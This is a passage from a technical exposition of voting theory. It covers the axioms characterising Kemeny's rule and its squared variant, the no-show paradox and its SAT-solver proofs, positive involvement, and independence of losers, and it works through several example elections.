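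Without the first clause of the Condorcet condition, the balanced cycle needs a different argument. Neutrality allows its result to be either the three rankings abc, bca and cab, the three rankings bac, acb and cba, or all six. Suppose the result included bac, and add one voter with the ballot bac. Now *b* beats *c* by 2 and *a* ties with both, so abc, bac and bca must all be results. But consistency would allow only bac, the one ranking in both the cycle's result and the new voter's. The cycle's result must therefore be abc, bca and cab.

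With two or more candidates, only Kemeny's rule is faithful among the three remaining rules, meaning that it gives a lone voter the ranking on that voter's ballot. One can therefore replace the requirement to respect majorities with two much milder ones, that the rule respect a single voter and that a candidate who ties with every other candidate can move freely in the ranking.

### What each axiom excludes

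The main theorem needs all three of its axioms. Without any one of them, other rules also satisfy the remaining two, and these rules can give different results in the 13-voter election.

| Axiom dropped | A rule that satisfies the others | Result for the 13 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Kemeny's rule with the pair *a*, *c* counted four times | bca |
| Ranking consistency | Slater's rule | abc, bca and cab tied |
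| Condorcet condition | Borda's rule | bac |

The first rule multiplies the margin of *c* over *a* by 4, raising it from 1 to 4, so the smallest majority to overrule is now the one for *a* over *b*, with a margin of 3. Swapping two adjacent candidates still improves a ranking exactly when a majority prefers the new order, so the rule satisfies both clauses of the Condorcet condition. Its only fault is that it treats one pair of candidates differently from the others.

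Slater's rule returns the rankings that go against the fewest majorities, however large those majorities are. For the 13 voters, abc, bca and cab each go against one. If a voter with the ballot bca joins them, consistency requires bca to win alone. The new voter reduces the margin of *a* over *b* from 3 to 2, but the majorities still form a cycle, so Slater's rule still returns all three rankings.

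Another option is to weaken consistency instead of dropping it. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* considers a version that requires only that if two electorates rank the same candidate last, the merged electorate does too. A rule other than Kemeny's satisfies this version and also ranks a Condorcet winner first. It repeatedly removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score, puts that candidate in the lowest free place, and recalculates the scores. For the 13 voters, it removes *c*, and *a* then beats *b*, so it returns abc.

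### Why a majority counts in proportion to its margin

Condorcet's principle determines which side of a pair should prevail, but not how much a large majority should count against several small ones. The comparison with Slater's rule suggests that consistency helps determine this weight. Nehring and Pivato (2018), in *The median rule in judgement aggregation*, isolate the weighting question in a more general setting, where a group must answer connected yes-or-no questions without contradicting itself. For a ranking, the questions have the form "Is *a* better than *b*?", and their median rule is Kemeny's rule.

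Their first axiom is based on a principle called supermajority efficiency. For any given size, one counts the majorities of at least that size that each ranking agrees with. The group should reject a ranking if another has at least as high a count for every size and a higher count for some size. This principle is enough to decide the 13-voter election. The ranking abc agrees with the majorities with margins of 9 and 3, while bca agrees with those of 9 and 1, and cab with those of 3 and 1.

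With more candidates, one ranking may agree with one large majority while another agrees with two smaller ones, and the principle no longer determines which to choose. Nehring and Pivato therefore extend it to several such problems taken together. The rules that satisfy both this extended principle and continuity are those that convert each margin into a gain and choose the ranking with the highest total gain. The gain can grow faster than the margin, so that near-unanimity counts for much more than a bare majority.

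Adding consistency forces the gain to be proportional to the margin, which gives the median rule. A majority of 90 to 10 has eight times the margin of one of 55 to 45, so anyone who thinks it should count for more than eight times as much must give up consistency or another of these axioms. Nehring and Pivato do not claim to improve on the theorem for rankings, where their assumptions are on the whole stronger, but their result also covers problems such as choosing a committee or sorting items into classes.

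### One family for Borda and Kemeny

Consistency for winners leads to scoring rules, while consistency for rankings is compatible with both scoring rules and Kemeny's rule. Lederer places scoring rules and Kemeny's rule in a single family, the bivariate scoring rules. Under these rules, each voter gives a collective ranking points for every pair of candidates it orders as the voter's ballot does, and deducts the same number for every pair it reverses. The number of points depends on the two candidates' positions on the ballot.

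Kemeny's rule gives every pair of candidates a weight of one. A scoring rule weights each pair by the difference between the scores for their two places in the voter's ranking. Under Borda's rule, this difference is the number of places between them, so reversing a voter's first and fourth choices counts three times as much as reversing the first and second. Other members of the family use other weights, such as the cube of the distance between the places.

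Lederer compares these rules in an election with seven voters. Three cast abcd, two cast bcda and two cast cdab, and the rule has to rank only *a*, *b* and *c*. The Borda scores on the full ballots are 11, 12 and 13, so Borda's rule returns cba. The rule with cubed distances also returns cba. Kemeny's rule returns the reverse, abc, because *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c* by 5 to 2, while *c* beats *a* by only 4 to 3.

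In this framework, a rule takes complete ballots and a separate list of the candidates to rank. The axioms for the whole family are anonymity, neutrality, continuity, faithfulness, ranking consistency and local agenda consistency. Local agenda consistency means that if a rule returns a ranking, any unbroken stretch of that ranking must remain a possible result when only the candidates in the stretch have to be ranked. The rule may still use the other candidates' places on the ballots.

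Adding one more axiom then gives either scoring rules or Kemeny's rule, depending on the axiom. The axiom for scoring rules is full agenda consistency, which requires that when some candidates leave the list, the others keep their order, whether or not they were neighbours. Suppose three voters put *a*, *b* and *c* in the same three places but in rotated order. If the points for the step from the highest to the lowest of these places do not equal the sum of the points for the two smaller steps between them, pairwise choices produce a cycle, which no ranking of the three candidates can match. The points must therefore add up, so each place has its own score.

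For Kemeny's rule, the extra axiom is independence of infeasible alternatives, under which only the voters' comparisons among the listed candidates may affect the result. If two voters have *a* and *b* in the same two places but in opposite order, the points cancel and the candidates tie. If *a* and *b* then move to any other places on the first ballot, with *a* still above *b*, neither voter's comparison has changed. The tie must therefore remain, so the new places must carry the same number of points as the old ones. Every pair of places thus counts equally, as it does under Kemeny's rule. Young's 1988 characterisation uses similar conditions on neighbouring candidates.

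The original theorem is often misstated as requiring only that a Condorcet winner always be ranked first. This weaker condition is enough within the family of bivariate scoring rules, where only Kemeny's rule satisfies it. Lederer also shows that the first clause of the Condorcet condition can replace the two axioms about lists of candidates. Continuity then makes the second clause unnecessary, because it excludes rules that add a second score to break ties.

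### Axioms for the squared rule

The squared version of Kemeny's rule is ranking-consistent too, because it also adds up a cost for each ballot. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, keep neutrality and consistency, add continuity, and replace the Condorcet condition with a requirement about proportional influence. If voters cast only two different rankings, the result must agree with each on a share of the disputed pairs equal to that ranking's share of the voters, rounded to a whole number of pairs. They prove that the squared rule is the only ranking rule with these properties.

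In the earlier example, where three voters cast abc and two cast bca, the two groups disagree on two pairs of candidates. The larger group's proportional share is 60 per cent of these, or 1.2 pairs, and the smaller group's is 0.8, so each share rounds to one pair. The only ranking that gives each group one pair and keeps b above c, as all five voters do, is bac. Kemeny's rule instead chooses abc, which gives the larger group both pairs.

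Ranking six hotels in New Haven by price and by guests' ratings illustrates the difference between the squared rule and Kemeny's rule. The two lists order ten pairs of hotels differently. Each time the weight on price falls by 10 percentage points, the squared rule swaps one pair, so the result moves gradually from the price list to the ratings list. Kemeny's rule returns the price list when price has more than half the weight and the ratings list when it has less. A user who gives price 60 per cent of the weight and ratings 40 per cent would reasonably expect the ratings to affect the result, but under Kemeny's rule they do not.

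A short calculation shows where the squares come from. Assume that a rule adds up a cost for each ballot, with no cost for a perfect match. Let ballot *v* be *d* swaps from ranking *r*, and let *s* be one swap closer to *v*. Mix one ballot *v* with 2*d* − 1 ballots identical to *r*. The *v* ballot's share of the disputed pairs is exactly half a pair, so *r* and *s* must tie. This gives

cost of *r* to *v* − cost of *s* to *v* = (2*d* − 1) × cost of one swap

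The first swap away from a ballot therefore adds 1 unit to the penalty, the second adds 3, the third adds 5, and so on, for a total of *d*² after *d* swaps.

This calculation proves the result among rules that add up such penalties, without assuming neutrality. The general proof starts from fewer assumptions, and Lederer and colleagues do not know whether neutrality or continuity is necessary there. In 2009, Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia conjectured that every neutral, consistent and continuous rule is additive in this way. If so, much of the general proof would reduce to the short calculation.

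Consistency gives no reason to prefer the median to the mean, because both characterisations rely on it. The choice depends on whether a group with 51 per cent of the votes should get its whole ranking or only about half of the disputed pairs. Majority control is easier to defend when the ranking decides who takes office, and proportional influence is easier to defend when people will use the whole list.

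### Recent work on ties and honest voting

Young and Levenglick's theorem concerns rankings without ties. Yoo and Escobedo later applied Kemeny's rule to rankings that allow ties and introduced a matching version of the extended Condorcet criterion. *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties* (2026) examines the structure of the rankings that the rule produces in this setting.

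In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) asks whether strategyproofness could replace consistency as an axiom. Lederer assumes that voters want a collective ranking as close as possible to their own in Kendall tau distance. A rule is then strategyproof if no voter can get a closer result by casting an insincere ballot. For three candidates, Kemeny's rule is strategyproof with suitable tie-breaking.

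Lederer proves that with four or more candidates and enough voters, no strategyproof rule always returns the majority ranking when one exists. Even without this requirement, no strategyproof rule both treats voters alike and respects unanimous preferences when there are five or more candidates and an even number of voters, or four candidates and a multiple of four voters. A computer search established the starting cases, and a proof assistant checked the complete theorem.

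For any number of candidates, Kemeny's rule satisfies a weaker condition that Bossert and Sprumont introduced in 2014. An insincere ballot can never move the result to a ranking that lies between the voter's true ranking and the result of voting honestly. An insincere voter can still get a result closer overall to their true ranking, but only one that reverses some pair on which they agreed with the honest result.

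## Adding voters: proofs by hand and by computer

Besides casting an insincere ballot, a voter can try to influence the result by staying at home. Participation requires that this never pays. Suppose a choice rule *f* always returns one winner, using some fixed method to break ties. It satisfies participation if, for any ballots *P* and any additional voter *i*,

*f*(*P* + *i*) is the same candidate as *f*(*P*), or one whom *i* ranks higher.

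Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams showed in 1983 that instant-runoff voting can violate this requirement, a failure they called the no-show paradox. Deliberate abstention is probably a minor worry, because a voter would have to know nearly all the other ballots to benefit from it. The more serious complaint is that voting sincerely can give a voter a worse outcome than not voting.

Scoring rules avoid the paradox. If *x* was ahead of *y* before the new voter arrived and *y* is ahead afterwards, the new ballot gave *y* more points than *x*, so the new voter ranks *y* above *x* and prefers the new result.

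*Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox* (Moulin, 1988) proves that with four or more candidates and at least 25 voters, no Condorcet rule that picks a single winner satisfies participation. With three candidates, some Condorcet rules satisfy participation, but none is winner-consistent. Neither property implies the other, and scoring rules satisfy both.

### When a candidate's supporters elect someone else

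The central step in the proof is to show that a Condorcet rule that satisfies participation cannot elect *x* if some candidate *y* beats *x* by a larger margin than anyone beats *y*.

To see why, let *k* be the largest margin that any candidate has over *y*. If *k* is negative, *y* is already the Condorcet winner. Otherwise, suppose that *x* wins, and add *k* + 1 voters who rank *x* first and *y* second. By participation, *x* must still win. But *y* gains *k* + 1 votes on every candidate except *x*, which is enough to beat them all. It also still beats *x*, because margins in an election are all odd or all even, so *y* led *x* by at least *k* + 2 and still leads by at least 1. The rule must therefore elect *y* as the Condorcet winner, which is a contradiction.

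This argument leaves *a* as the only possible winner of the 13-voter election. Candidate *b* beats *c* by 9, and no candidate beats *b* by more than 3, so *c* cannot win. Candidate *a* beats *b* by 3, and no candidate beats *a* by more than 1, so *b* cannot win. Kemeny's rule and maximin both elect *a*, as participation requires.

Black's rule elects *b*, the Borda winner, because there is no Condorcet winner. Now add two voters with the ballot bac, one at a time. After the first, *a* and *c* tie head to head, so there is still no Condorcet winner, and *b* wins with 18 Borda points to *a*'s 15. After the second, *a* beats both rivals by one vote and wins, so the second voter, whose favourite was *b*, would have got a better result by not voting.

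The argument never rules out a maximin winner, because no other candidate has a smaller worst defeat. Proving Moulin's theorem therefore requires linking several elections and using voters' lower preferences as well as their first choices.

### Why three candidates are easier

Maximin satisfies participation when there are three candidates and a fixed order breaks ties. Suppose *x* was winning and a voter arrives who prefers *x* to *y*. With only three candidates, this voter must rank *x* first or *y* last:

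- If *x* is first, both of *x*'s margins rise by 1, so *x*'s worst margin rises by 1. The worst margin of *y* cannot rise by more than that.
- If *y* is last, both of *y*'s margins fall by 1, so *y*'s worst margin falls by 1. The worst margin of *x* cannot fall by more than that.

Either way, *y* cannot overtake *x*. Kemeny's rule elects the same candidates as maximin when there are three, so it satisfies participation too.

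Brandt, Dong and Peters proved that if a rule satisfies Condorcet's principle and participation with three candidates, and its result stays the same when every ballot is doubled, then it must always choose from among the maximin winners. The argument about *x* and *y* proves this for most patterns of margins. The remaining case is a cycle in which *a* beats *b* by at least as much as *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a* by less than either. Maximin elects *a*, but the earlier argument does not exclude *c*. If *c* won, one could double the ballots and add voters with the ballot bca until *b*'s lead over *c* became the largest of the three. By the earlier argument, the rule would then have to elect *a*. This would violate participation, because the new voters rank *a* last and *c* would have won without them.

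With four candidates, joining the election can give a voter a worse result under maximin, because the voter can rank the original winner second and the new winner third. Suppose one voter casts abdc, two cast bdca, two cast cabd and one casts dcab. Candidates *b* and *c* tie under maximin, each with a worst margin of −2. If the tie-break favours *b*, adding a voter with the ballot abcd changes the worst margin of *b* to −3, against *a*, and that of *c* to −1. Candidate *c* then wins, although the new voter prefers *b*. If the tie-break favours *c*, adding a voter with the ballot dcba instead makes *b* win, although that voter prefers *c*.

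### The question as a logical formula

Moulin's proof needed 25 voters, and Keyvan Kardel reduced this to 21 in 2014. To find the exact number, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, used the kind of program that later settled the smallest number of voters for winner consistency. Their formula has a true-or-false variable for every combination of an election and a candidate, which is true if the candidate wins that election. It then imposes three kinds of condition:

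- Exactly one candidate wins each election.
- If an election has a Condorcet winner, that candidate wins.
- If *x* wins and a voter joins, the new winner is *x* or a candidate whom that voter ranks above *x*.

Any way of meeting all the conditions describes a voting rule with the desired properties. If the solver proves that the conditions can't all be met, no such rule exists.

The formula would be far too long if written out directly. Four candidates allow 24 ballots, so 12 voters can vote in 24¹², or about 37 million billion, ways. Brandt, Geist and Peters therefore began with rules that depend only on the margins. Each additional voter multiplies the number of possible margin tables by about 1.5 instead of 24. The formula for up to 15 voters still had 50 million variables and 2 billion conditions. Their program took six and a half hours to write it, and the solver took 50 minutes to process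 it.

They found that a suitable rule exists for up to 11 voters, but that no rule based on margins works for 12. This left open whether a rule that uses other information from the ballots could work for 12. They extracted from the 12-voter formula a small set of contradictory conditions, where dropping any one condition removes the contradiction. The elections in this set used only 10 of the 24 possible ballots, and every election contained the ballots abdc, bdca, cabd and dcab. They then restricted the search to elections of this form and dropped the assumption that only margins matter. The solver again found a contradiction, and this one was short enough to check by hand.

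### The twelve-voter proof

The proof starts with ten voters, of whom two cast abdc, three cast bdca, three cast cabd and two cast dcab. Exchanging *a* with *d* and *b* with *c* produces the same ten ballots, so it is enough to show that neither *a* nor *b* can win. The same argument with the names exchanged then excludes *d* and *c*.

Some steps remove voters. By participation, a voter's departure cannot lead to a result that this voter prefers, so if a voter's last choice is winning, it must still win after the voter leaves.

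1. Suppose *a* or *b* wins, and let two voters with the ballot abcd join. There are now 12 voters, and *a* or *b* must still win.
2. If *a* wins among the 12, let two bdca voters leave and one acdb voter join. Candidate *a* is last on the ballots that leave and first on the one that arrives, so *a* must still win. But *c* now beats every rival by 1.
3. If *b* wins among the 12, let one dcab voter and two cabd voters leave. The winner must now be *b* or *d*, since the cabd voters would prefer *c* or *a* to *b*.
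4. If *b* wins after step 3, let two badc voters join. Their favourite must still win, but *a* now beats *b* and *c* by 1 and *d* by 3.
5. If *d* wins after step 3, let one abcd voter leave and three dcba voters join. Candidate *d* must still win, but *b* now beats *a* and *c* by 1 and *d* by 3.

Every case ends with a Condorcet winner whom the rule cannot elect. Step 4 of the paper's written proof adds only one badc voter, which leaves *a* and *c* tied. It should add two, as in the diagram on the 2016 poster by Brandt, Geist and Peters.

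The proof extends to more candidates if the extra ones are placed at the bottom of every ballot. When there is only one voter, that voter's favourite, who is one of the original four, must win by Condorcet's principle. If an extra candidate won after another voter joined, that voter would have preferred the previous winner and would have done better by not voting. Adding the voters one at a time therefore shows that no extra candidate ever wins.

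Earlier hand proofs did not use the symmetry that halves the work here, and nobody had programmed the solver to look for it. The impossibility for 12 voters no longer depends on trusting the software, since a reader can recompute the margins by hand in a few minutes.

### What the rule for eleven voters looks like

The positive result for 11 voters is harder to interpret. The solver's rule is a lookup table that assigns a winner to each of the 1,204,215 margin tables that up to 11 voters can generate with four candidates. The rule never elects a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same other candidate. It always chooses the winner from the smallest group whose members beat everyone outside it, so it never elects a Condorcet loser.

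The computer's rule selects a maximin winner in 99.8 per cent of the margin tables and a Kemeny winner in 98 per cent. Much of this agreement is guaranteed, because 80 per cent of the tables have a Condorcet winner, whom all three rules must elect. In the remaining tables, the computer's rule fails to select a maximin winner about once in 100 cases and a Kemeny winner about once in 10.

A committee of 11 could use this table to choose among four candidates without risking the no-show paradox, but few committees would accept a rule that nobody can state in words. Brandt, Geist and Peters could not determine whether having five candidates makes the paradox unavoidable with fewer voters, because the 120 possible ballots made the search too large.

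If a rule may return several tied winners, the number of voters at which the impossibility begins depends on how voters compare sets of candidates. It is 17 if they judge a set by its best candidate and 14 if they judge it by its worst. The previous proof for the worst-candidate case needed 971 voters, five candidates and an extra axiom. Some rules that use lotteries satisfy weaker forms of participation.

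### A Kemeny winner that loses by gaining support

The same methods show that Kemeny's rule exhibits the paradox with far fewer voters than it takes for every Condorcet rule to do so. With four candidates, Kemeny's rule fails from four voters onwards, however one breaks ties between Kemeny winners, while maximin fails from seven voters onwards.

In the four-voter example, with the candidates renamed, the ballots are abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc. All four ballots are Kemeny rankings, so any candidate could win on a tie-break. Suppose *d* wins. Without the voter who cast abcd, the only Kemeny ranking is cdab, so *c* wins, and that voter prefers *c* to *d*. The example is symmetric among the four candidates, so whoever wins, the voter who ranks the winner last would get a better result by not voting.

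The failure does not depend on starting from a tie. Consider 11 voters:

- three voters cast abcd,
- four voters cast bcda,
- four voters cast dabc.

Candidate *a* beats *b* and *c* by 3 votes each, *b* beats *c* by 11, *b* and *c* each beat *d* by 3, and *d* beats *a* by 5. The only Kemeny ranking is abcd, which contradicts only the majority for *d* over *a*. Now two voters with the ballot adbc join, one after the other.

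| Total distance to the ballots | 11 voters | 12 voters | 13 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| abcd | 24 | 26 | 28 |
| dabc | 25 | 26 | 27 |

No other ranking is best at any stage. Candidate *a* wins at first, *a* and *d* tie after one new ballot, and *d* wins alone after two. Both new voters ranked *a* first, yet together their ballots made *a* lose. If a fixed order breaks the tie in favour of *d*, the first new voter would have done better not to vote, and if it favours *a*, the second would have.

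This happens because Kemeny's rule compares each ballot with whole rankings. The ballot adbc is two swaps from abcd but only one from dabc. It helps *a* against *d*, but it also ranks *d* above *b* and *c*, and those two comparisons had kept *d* from the top. The example satisfies the condition in Moulin's argument, since *d* beats *a* by 5 and no candidate beats *d* by more than 3.

If the newcomers care about the whole ranking, voting helped them, because the result was two swaps from their ballot before they voted and is one swap away afterwards. Kemeny's rule always satisfies this version of participation, in which voting never moves the result farther from the voter's own ranking in Kendall tau distance. Let *r* be a Kemeny ranking before a voter arrives, and let *s* be one afterwards. Before the voter arrived, the total distance of *r* from the ballots was no greater than that of *s*.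 If the new ballot were closer to *r* than to *s*, *r* would now have a strictly smaller total, and *s* could not be a Kemeny ranking. As with consistency, Kemeny's rule satisfies participation for whole rankings but not when only the top candidate matters.

### Positive involvement and the price of avoiding ties

The newcomers' experience violates positive involvement, a weaker requirement than participation. It requires only that if *x* is among the winners, adding a voter who ranks *x* alone in first place does not make *x* lose. Maximin satisfies it with any number of candidates, since such a ballot raises *x*'s worst margin by 1 and no other candidate's by more. Condorcet's principle is therefore compatible with positive involvement, though not with participation.

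*Condorcet's principle and the strong no-show paradoxes* (2014) proves that if voters may rank candidates as equal and there are at least four candidates, every Condorcet rule, including maximin, sometimes makes a candidate lose because of a ballot that ranks that candidate first. Maximin never does this when the candidate is alone in first place, so its failures must involve ballots with a tie at the top.

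Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, proved that no voting rule satisfies all of the following:

- **Condorcet winner criterion:** a Condorcet winner is the only winner.
- **Condorcet loser criterion:** a Condorcet loser is not among the winners.
- **Positive involvement:** as defined above.
- **Resolvability:** if several candidates tie for the win, then for each of them there is a single additional ballot that would make that candidate the only winner.

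Resolvability keeps ties from being too common by requiring that, for any tied candidate, one added vote could break the tie in that candidate's favour.

The proof repeatedly uses the argument about *x* and *y*. It begins with 219 voters and five candidates, of whom *d* is a Condorcet loser. Candidate *e* beats *b* by 91, and nobody beats *e* by more than 87, so *b* cannot win. Similar comparisons rule out *c* and *e*, and the Condorcet loser criterion rules out *d*, so *a* wins. When 26 voters who rank *a* first join, *a* must remain among the winners. If *a* is tied, then by resolvability one more ballot can make *a* the only winner. Seven voters who rank *d* first then leave. If *d* won without them, *d* would still be among the winners when they returned, but *a* was the only winner with them present, so *d* cannot win. The margins now rule out everyone except *b* and *d*, so *b* wins.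 The same steps, repeated with voters who rank *b* first, lead to an election where the margins rule out everyone except *d*, and positive involvement again rules out *d*.

For each of the four criteria, some rule fails it but satisfies the other three, so none of the criteria is redundant. Holliday gives the first four rules in this table, and Kemeny's rule fails the same criterion as ranked pairs.

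| Rule | Criterion it gives up |
|---|---|
| Borda's rule | Condorcet winner |
| Maximin | Condorcet loser |
| Ranked pairs | Positive involvement |
| Split Cycle | Resolvability |
| Kemeny's rule | Positive involvement |

The entry for maximin applies when voters may rank candidates as equal. If ballots must be strict, maximin also fails resolvability, but a version that breaks ties by comparing the candidates' second-worst margins, then their third-worst, and so on, satisfies it.

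Kemeny's rule puts a Condorcet winner first and a Condorcet loser last, so it meets the first two criteria. It also satisfies resolvability. If *x* is one of several Kemeny winners, some Kemeny ranking has *x* on top, and we can add a voter whose ballot is that ranking. The ranking's total distance stays the same while every other ranking's total rises, so it becomes the only Kemeny ranking and *x* the only winner. The rule violates positive involvement, because in the example with 11 voters the second added voter turned a tie between *a* and *d* into a win for *d* alone.

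How much this matters depends on how strong a requirement positive involvement is. Joaquín Pérez, who studied it in 2001, regarded it as the minimum a rule must satisfy to respond coherently to new voters. Holliday finds that too strong and proposes a milder minimum, which applies only when the new voter ranks *x* first and leaves all the others unranked or tied. Kemeny's rule satisfies the milder condition, because such a ballot adds no disagreements to a ranking with *x* on top. In the example, *a* would have kept winning if the two newcomers had named only *a*. Kemeny's rule can therefore penalise voters for reporting their second choice, which is a drawback in an election where they may leave places blank.

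Holliday shows that the impossibility remains even if up to *n* additional ballots, for any fixed number *n*, may be used to make a tied candidate the only winner. A rule that satisfies the other three criteria must therefore produce some ties that even a thousand well-chosen ballots could not break in favour of a particular tied candidate. With three candidates, Kemeny's rule satisfies all four criteria. It is still unknown whether any rule does so with exactly four candidates.

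## Removing a losing candidate when one winner is chosen

In 1969, voters chose a name for the Canadian city formed by merging Fort William and Port Arthur. *Strategic Candidacy Equilibria for Common Voting Rules* (Lang, Maudet and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the vote split between "Lakehead" and "The Lakehead", and "Thunder Bay" won. If only one of those two names had been on the ballot, the result would probably have been different.

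Independence of losers rules out such cases. It requires that when a candidate who did not win leaves the election, and every voter keeps the others in the same order, the winner or winners stay the same:

*f*(*P* without *x*) = *f*(*P*), whenever *x* is not in *f*(*P*).

*The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (2024) defines a spoiler as a loser whose removal changes the set of winners, so the condition bans spoilers. Economists who study candidates' decisions to run call a version of the condition strong candidate stability, in which every potential candidate is running at the start. Brandt, Geist and Strobel (2016), in *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes*, call a violation of the condition the agenda contraction paradox. Their definition allows several losers to be removed at once, but if removing one loser never changes the winner in any election,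 removing several doesn't either, because they can be removed one at a time.

### Arrow's condition and Nash's condition

Many authors call this requirement "independence of irrelevant alternatives", a name that also belongs to two other conditions.

The better-known condition is Kenneth Arrow's, which concerns the collective order of a pair of candidates. As stated in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020), it requires that if every voter orders *x* and *y* the same way in two elections, and *x* defeats *y* in the first, then *x* must defeat *y* in the second. Both elections have the same candidates, and only the voters' opinions of the other candidates change.

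Kemeny's rule fails Arrow's condition. In the 13-voter election it returns abc, which places *a* above *c*. If every voter moves *b* to the bottom of the ballot, six ballots become acb and seven become cab, so the Kemeny ranking becomes cab. This reverses the collective order of *a* and *c*, although no voter has changed how they rank those two.

Arrow's condition applies to each set of candidates separately. A rule could copy one voter's ballot when three candidates run and use majority rule when two run. It would satisfy Arrow's condition, but it would fail independence of losers whenever that voter's favourite lost a two-way vote.

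The other condition comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. Applied to voting, it requires a winner to keep winning when other candidates are removed. This is the same as independence of losers for a rule that always elects exactly one candidate, but the two can differ when there are ties. Suppose three voters rank the candidates abc, bca and cab, and the rule declares all three candidates tied. If *b* leaves, *c* beats *a* by 2 to 1. Nash's condition still requires *a* to remain a winner, while independence of losers doesn't apply because *b* was not a loser.

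### Why every winner of a cycle is vulnerable

Because the majorities in the 13-voter election form a cycle, the departure of one loser changes the result, whoever wins:

| Winner with all three running | Rules that elect this candidate | Loser who leaves | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Kemeny, maximin, plurality, instant-runoff | *b* | *c* beats *a* 7–6 |
| *b* | Borda, Black | *c* | *a* beats *b* 8–5 |
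| *c* | – | *a* | *b* beats *c* 11–2 |

The loser who leaves is always the one whom the winner beats, which leaves the winner facing the rival who beats it.

A rule that declares two candidates tied also fails the test. Once the losing third candidate is removed, a majority prefers one of the tied candidates to the other, so the set of winners changes. A rule passes only if it declares all three candidates tied, because then there is no loser to remove. Copeland's rule does this, so it passes in this election.

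The argument assumes only that the majority decides when two candidates remain, so it applies to Borda's rule, plurality and instant-runoff voting as much as to Condorcet rules. Every rule with a single winner fails the test here, so Kemeny's rule cannot be faulted for failing it.

Grofman gave a general form of the argument in *Some Notes on Voting Schemes and the Will of the Majority* in 1969. Suppose a rule elects only *s*, and *s* would still win after any set of losers left. If everyone except *s* and one rival leaves, *s* must still win, so a majority prefers *s* to that rival. The same holds for each rival, so *s* is the Condorcet winner. Therefore, if there is no Condorcet winner and the rule elects a single candidate, the departure of some set of losers would change the result, however many candidates there are.

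If no two candidates tie head to head, a rule that satisfies independence of losers must therefore either elect a Condorcet winner or return at least three tied winners. A crude rule of this kind elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise returns a tie among all candidates. More selective rules exist, but they too must leave some elections undecided or settle them by lottery.

### What a Condorcet winner guarantees

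A Condorcet winner beats every rival, so it still beats those who remain after others leave. Any Condorcet rule must therefore keep electing it, however many losers drop out. Grofman proved this too, although his wording could suggest that Condorcet rules pass the test in all elections. His proof assumes that a Condorcet winner exists, and the 13-voter election shows that this assumption is necessary.

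Suppose a Condorcet rule elects a single candidate. Grofman's two results together show that this candidate still wins whichever losers are removed if and only if it is the Condorcet winner. With single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, there is always a Condorcet winner, so Condorcet rules satisfy independence of losers in all such elections.

Dasgupta and Maskin, in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, show that simple majority rule satisfies five standard axioms together on a larger class of preference patterns than essentially any other rule. The axioms are independence of irrelevant alternatives, anonymity, neutrality, respect for unanimous preferences, and giving a decisive result in almost every case.

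Under instant-runoff voting, removing a losing candidate can change the winner. Holliday and Pacuit illustrate this in *Split Cycle* with a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. Among 100 voters, 37 rank the Republican first, the Democrat second and the Progressive third. Another 29 rank the Democrat first and the Progressive second, and 34 rank the Progressive first and the Democrat second. The Democrat beats the Progressive by 66 to 34 and the Republican by 63 to 37, but has the fewest first places, so instant-runoff voting eliminates the Democrat and elects the Progressive. If the Republican had not run, the Democrat would have won.

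Removing a losing candidate can change the winner under Borda's rule even when the rule initially elects the Condorcet winner. In Condorcet's example with 81 voters, the Condorcet winner is *a* and the Borda winner is *b*. If a candidate *d* is added whom every voter ranks directly below *a*, Borda's rule elects *a*, but removing *d* makes *b* the winner again.

| Borda score | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
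|---|---|---|---|---|
| With *d* running | 182 | 149 | 54 | 101 |
| Without *d* | 101 | 109 | 33 | – |

With all four candidates, *a* is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner. If *d* leaves, *b* becomes the Borda winner. No voter preferred *d* to *a*, but *a* gained 81 points from *d*'s presence, while *b* gained only 40. A party could exploit this by nominating a weaker copy of its own candidate. In this election, the copy would not change the winner under any Condorcet rule, because *a* beats every other candidate with or without it.

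### Unanimity and stability force a dictator

One might hope to escape the impossibility by giving up majority rule between two candidates, perhaps by requiring a supermajority or favouring an incumbent. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, proved that this does not help. Their theorem has the following assumptions:

- There are at least three potential candidates and at least two voters, and no candidate is also a voter.
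- For every set of candidates who might run, and for all possible strict rankings by the voters, the rule elects exactly one of those running.
- The result depends only on how the voters rank the candidates who are running.
- **Unanimity:** if every voter ranks the same candidate first among those running, that candidate wins.
- **Strong candidate stability:** if all potential candidates run, the withdrawal of any one loser leaves the winner unchanged.

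Any such rule has a dictator, a voter whose favourite wins whenever all or all but one of the potential candidates run. The theorem does not assume anonymity, neutrality or any form of majority rule. The rule can use a different method when fewer candidates run. With six potential candidates, for instance, the dictator must decide the winner when five or six run, but a fair vote might decide it when only three do.

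Dutta and colleagues were interested in candidates' incentives, so they also studied a condition called candidate stability. It requires that when all potential candidates run, none would prefer the result if they withdrew. Dutta and colleagues assume that candidates rank themselves first, so a winner never wants to withdraw.

If candidates have no vote, this condition is equivalent to the strong version. Suppose *x* loses, and *x*'s withdrawal would change the winner from *y* to *z*. If *x* prefers *z* to *y*, *x* will withdraw. The rule cannot take that preference into account, because *x* does not vote. It can therefore remove the incentive to withdraw in every case only if a loser's withdrawal never changes the winner.

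The theorem resembles Arrow's impossibility theorem, but Arrow's theorem does not apply directly. Its reasoning requires the choices from different sets of candidates to fit a single collective ranking, while strong candidate stability compares only the full set with the sets that lack one candidate. The original proof was long for this reason. In *Candidate Stability and Nonbinary Social Choice*, Ehlers and Weymark (2001) gave a shorter proof using Grether and Plott's version of Arrow's theorem, which requires only the larger sets of candidates.

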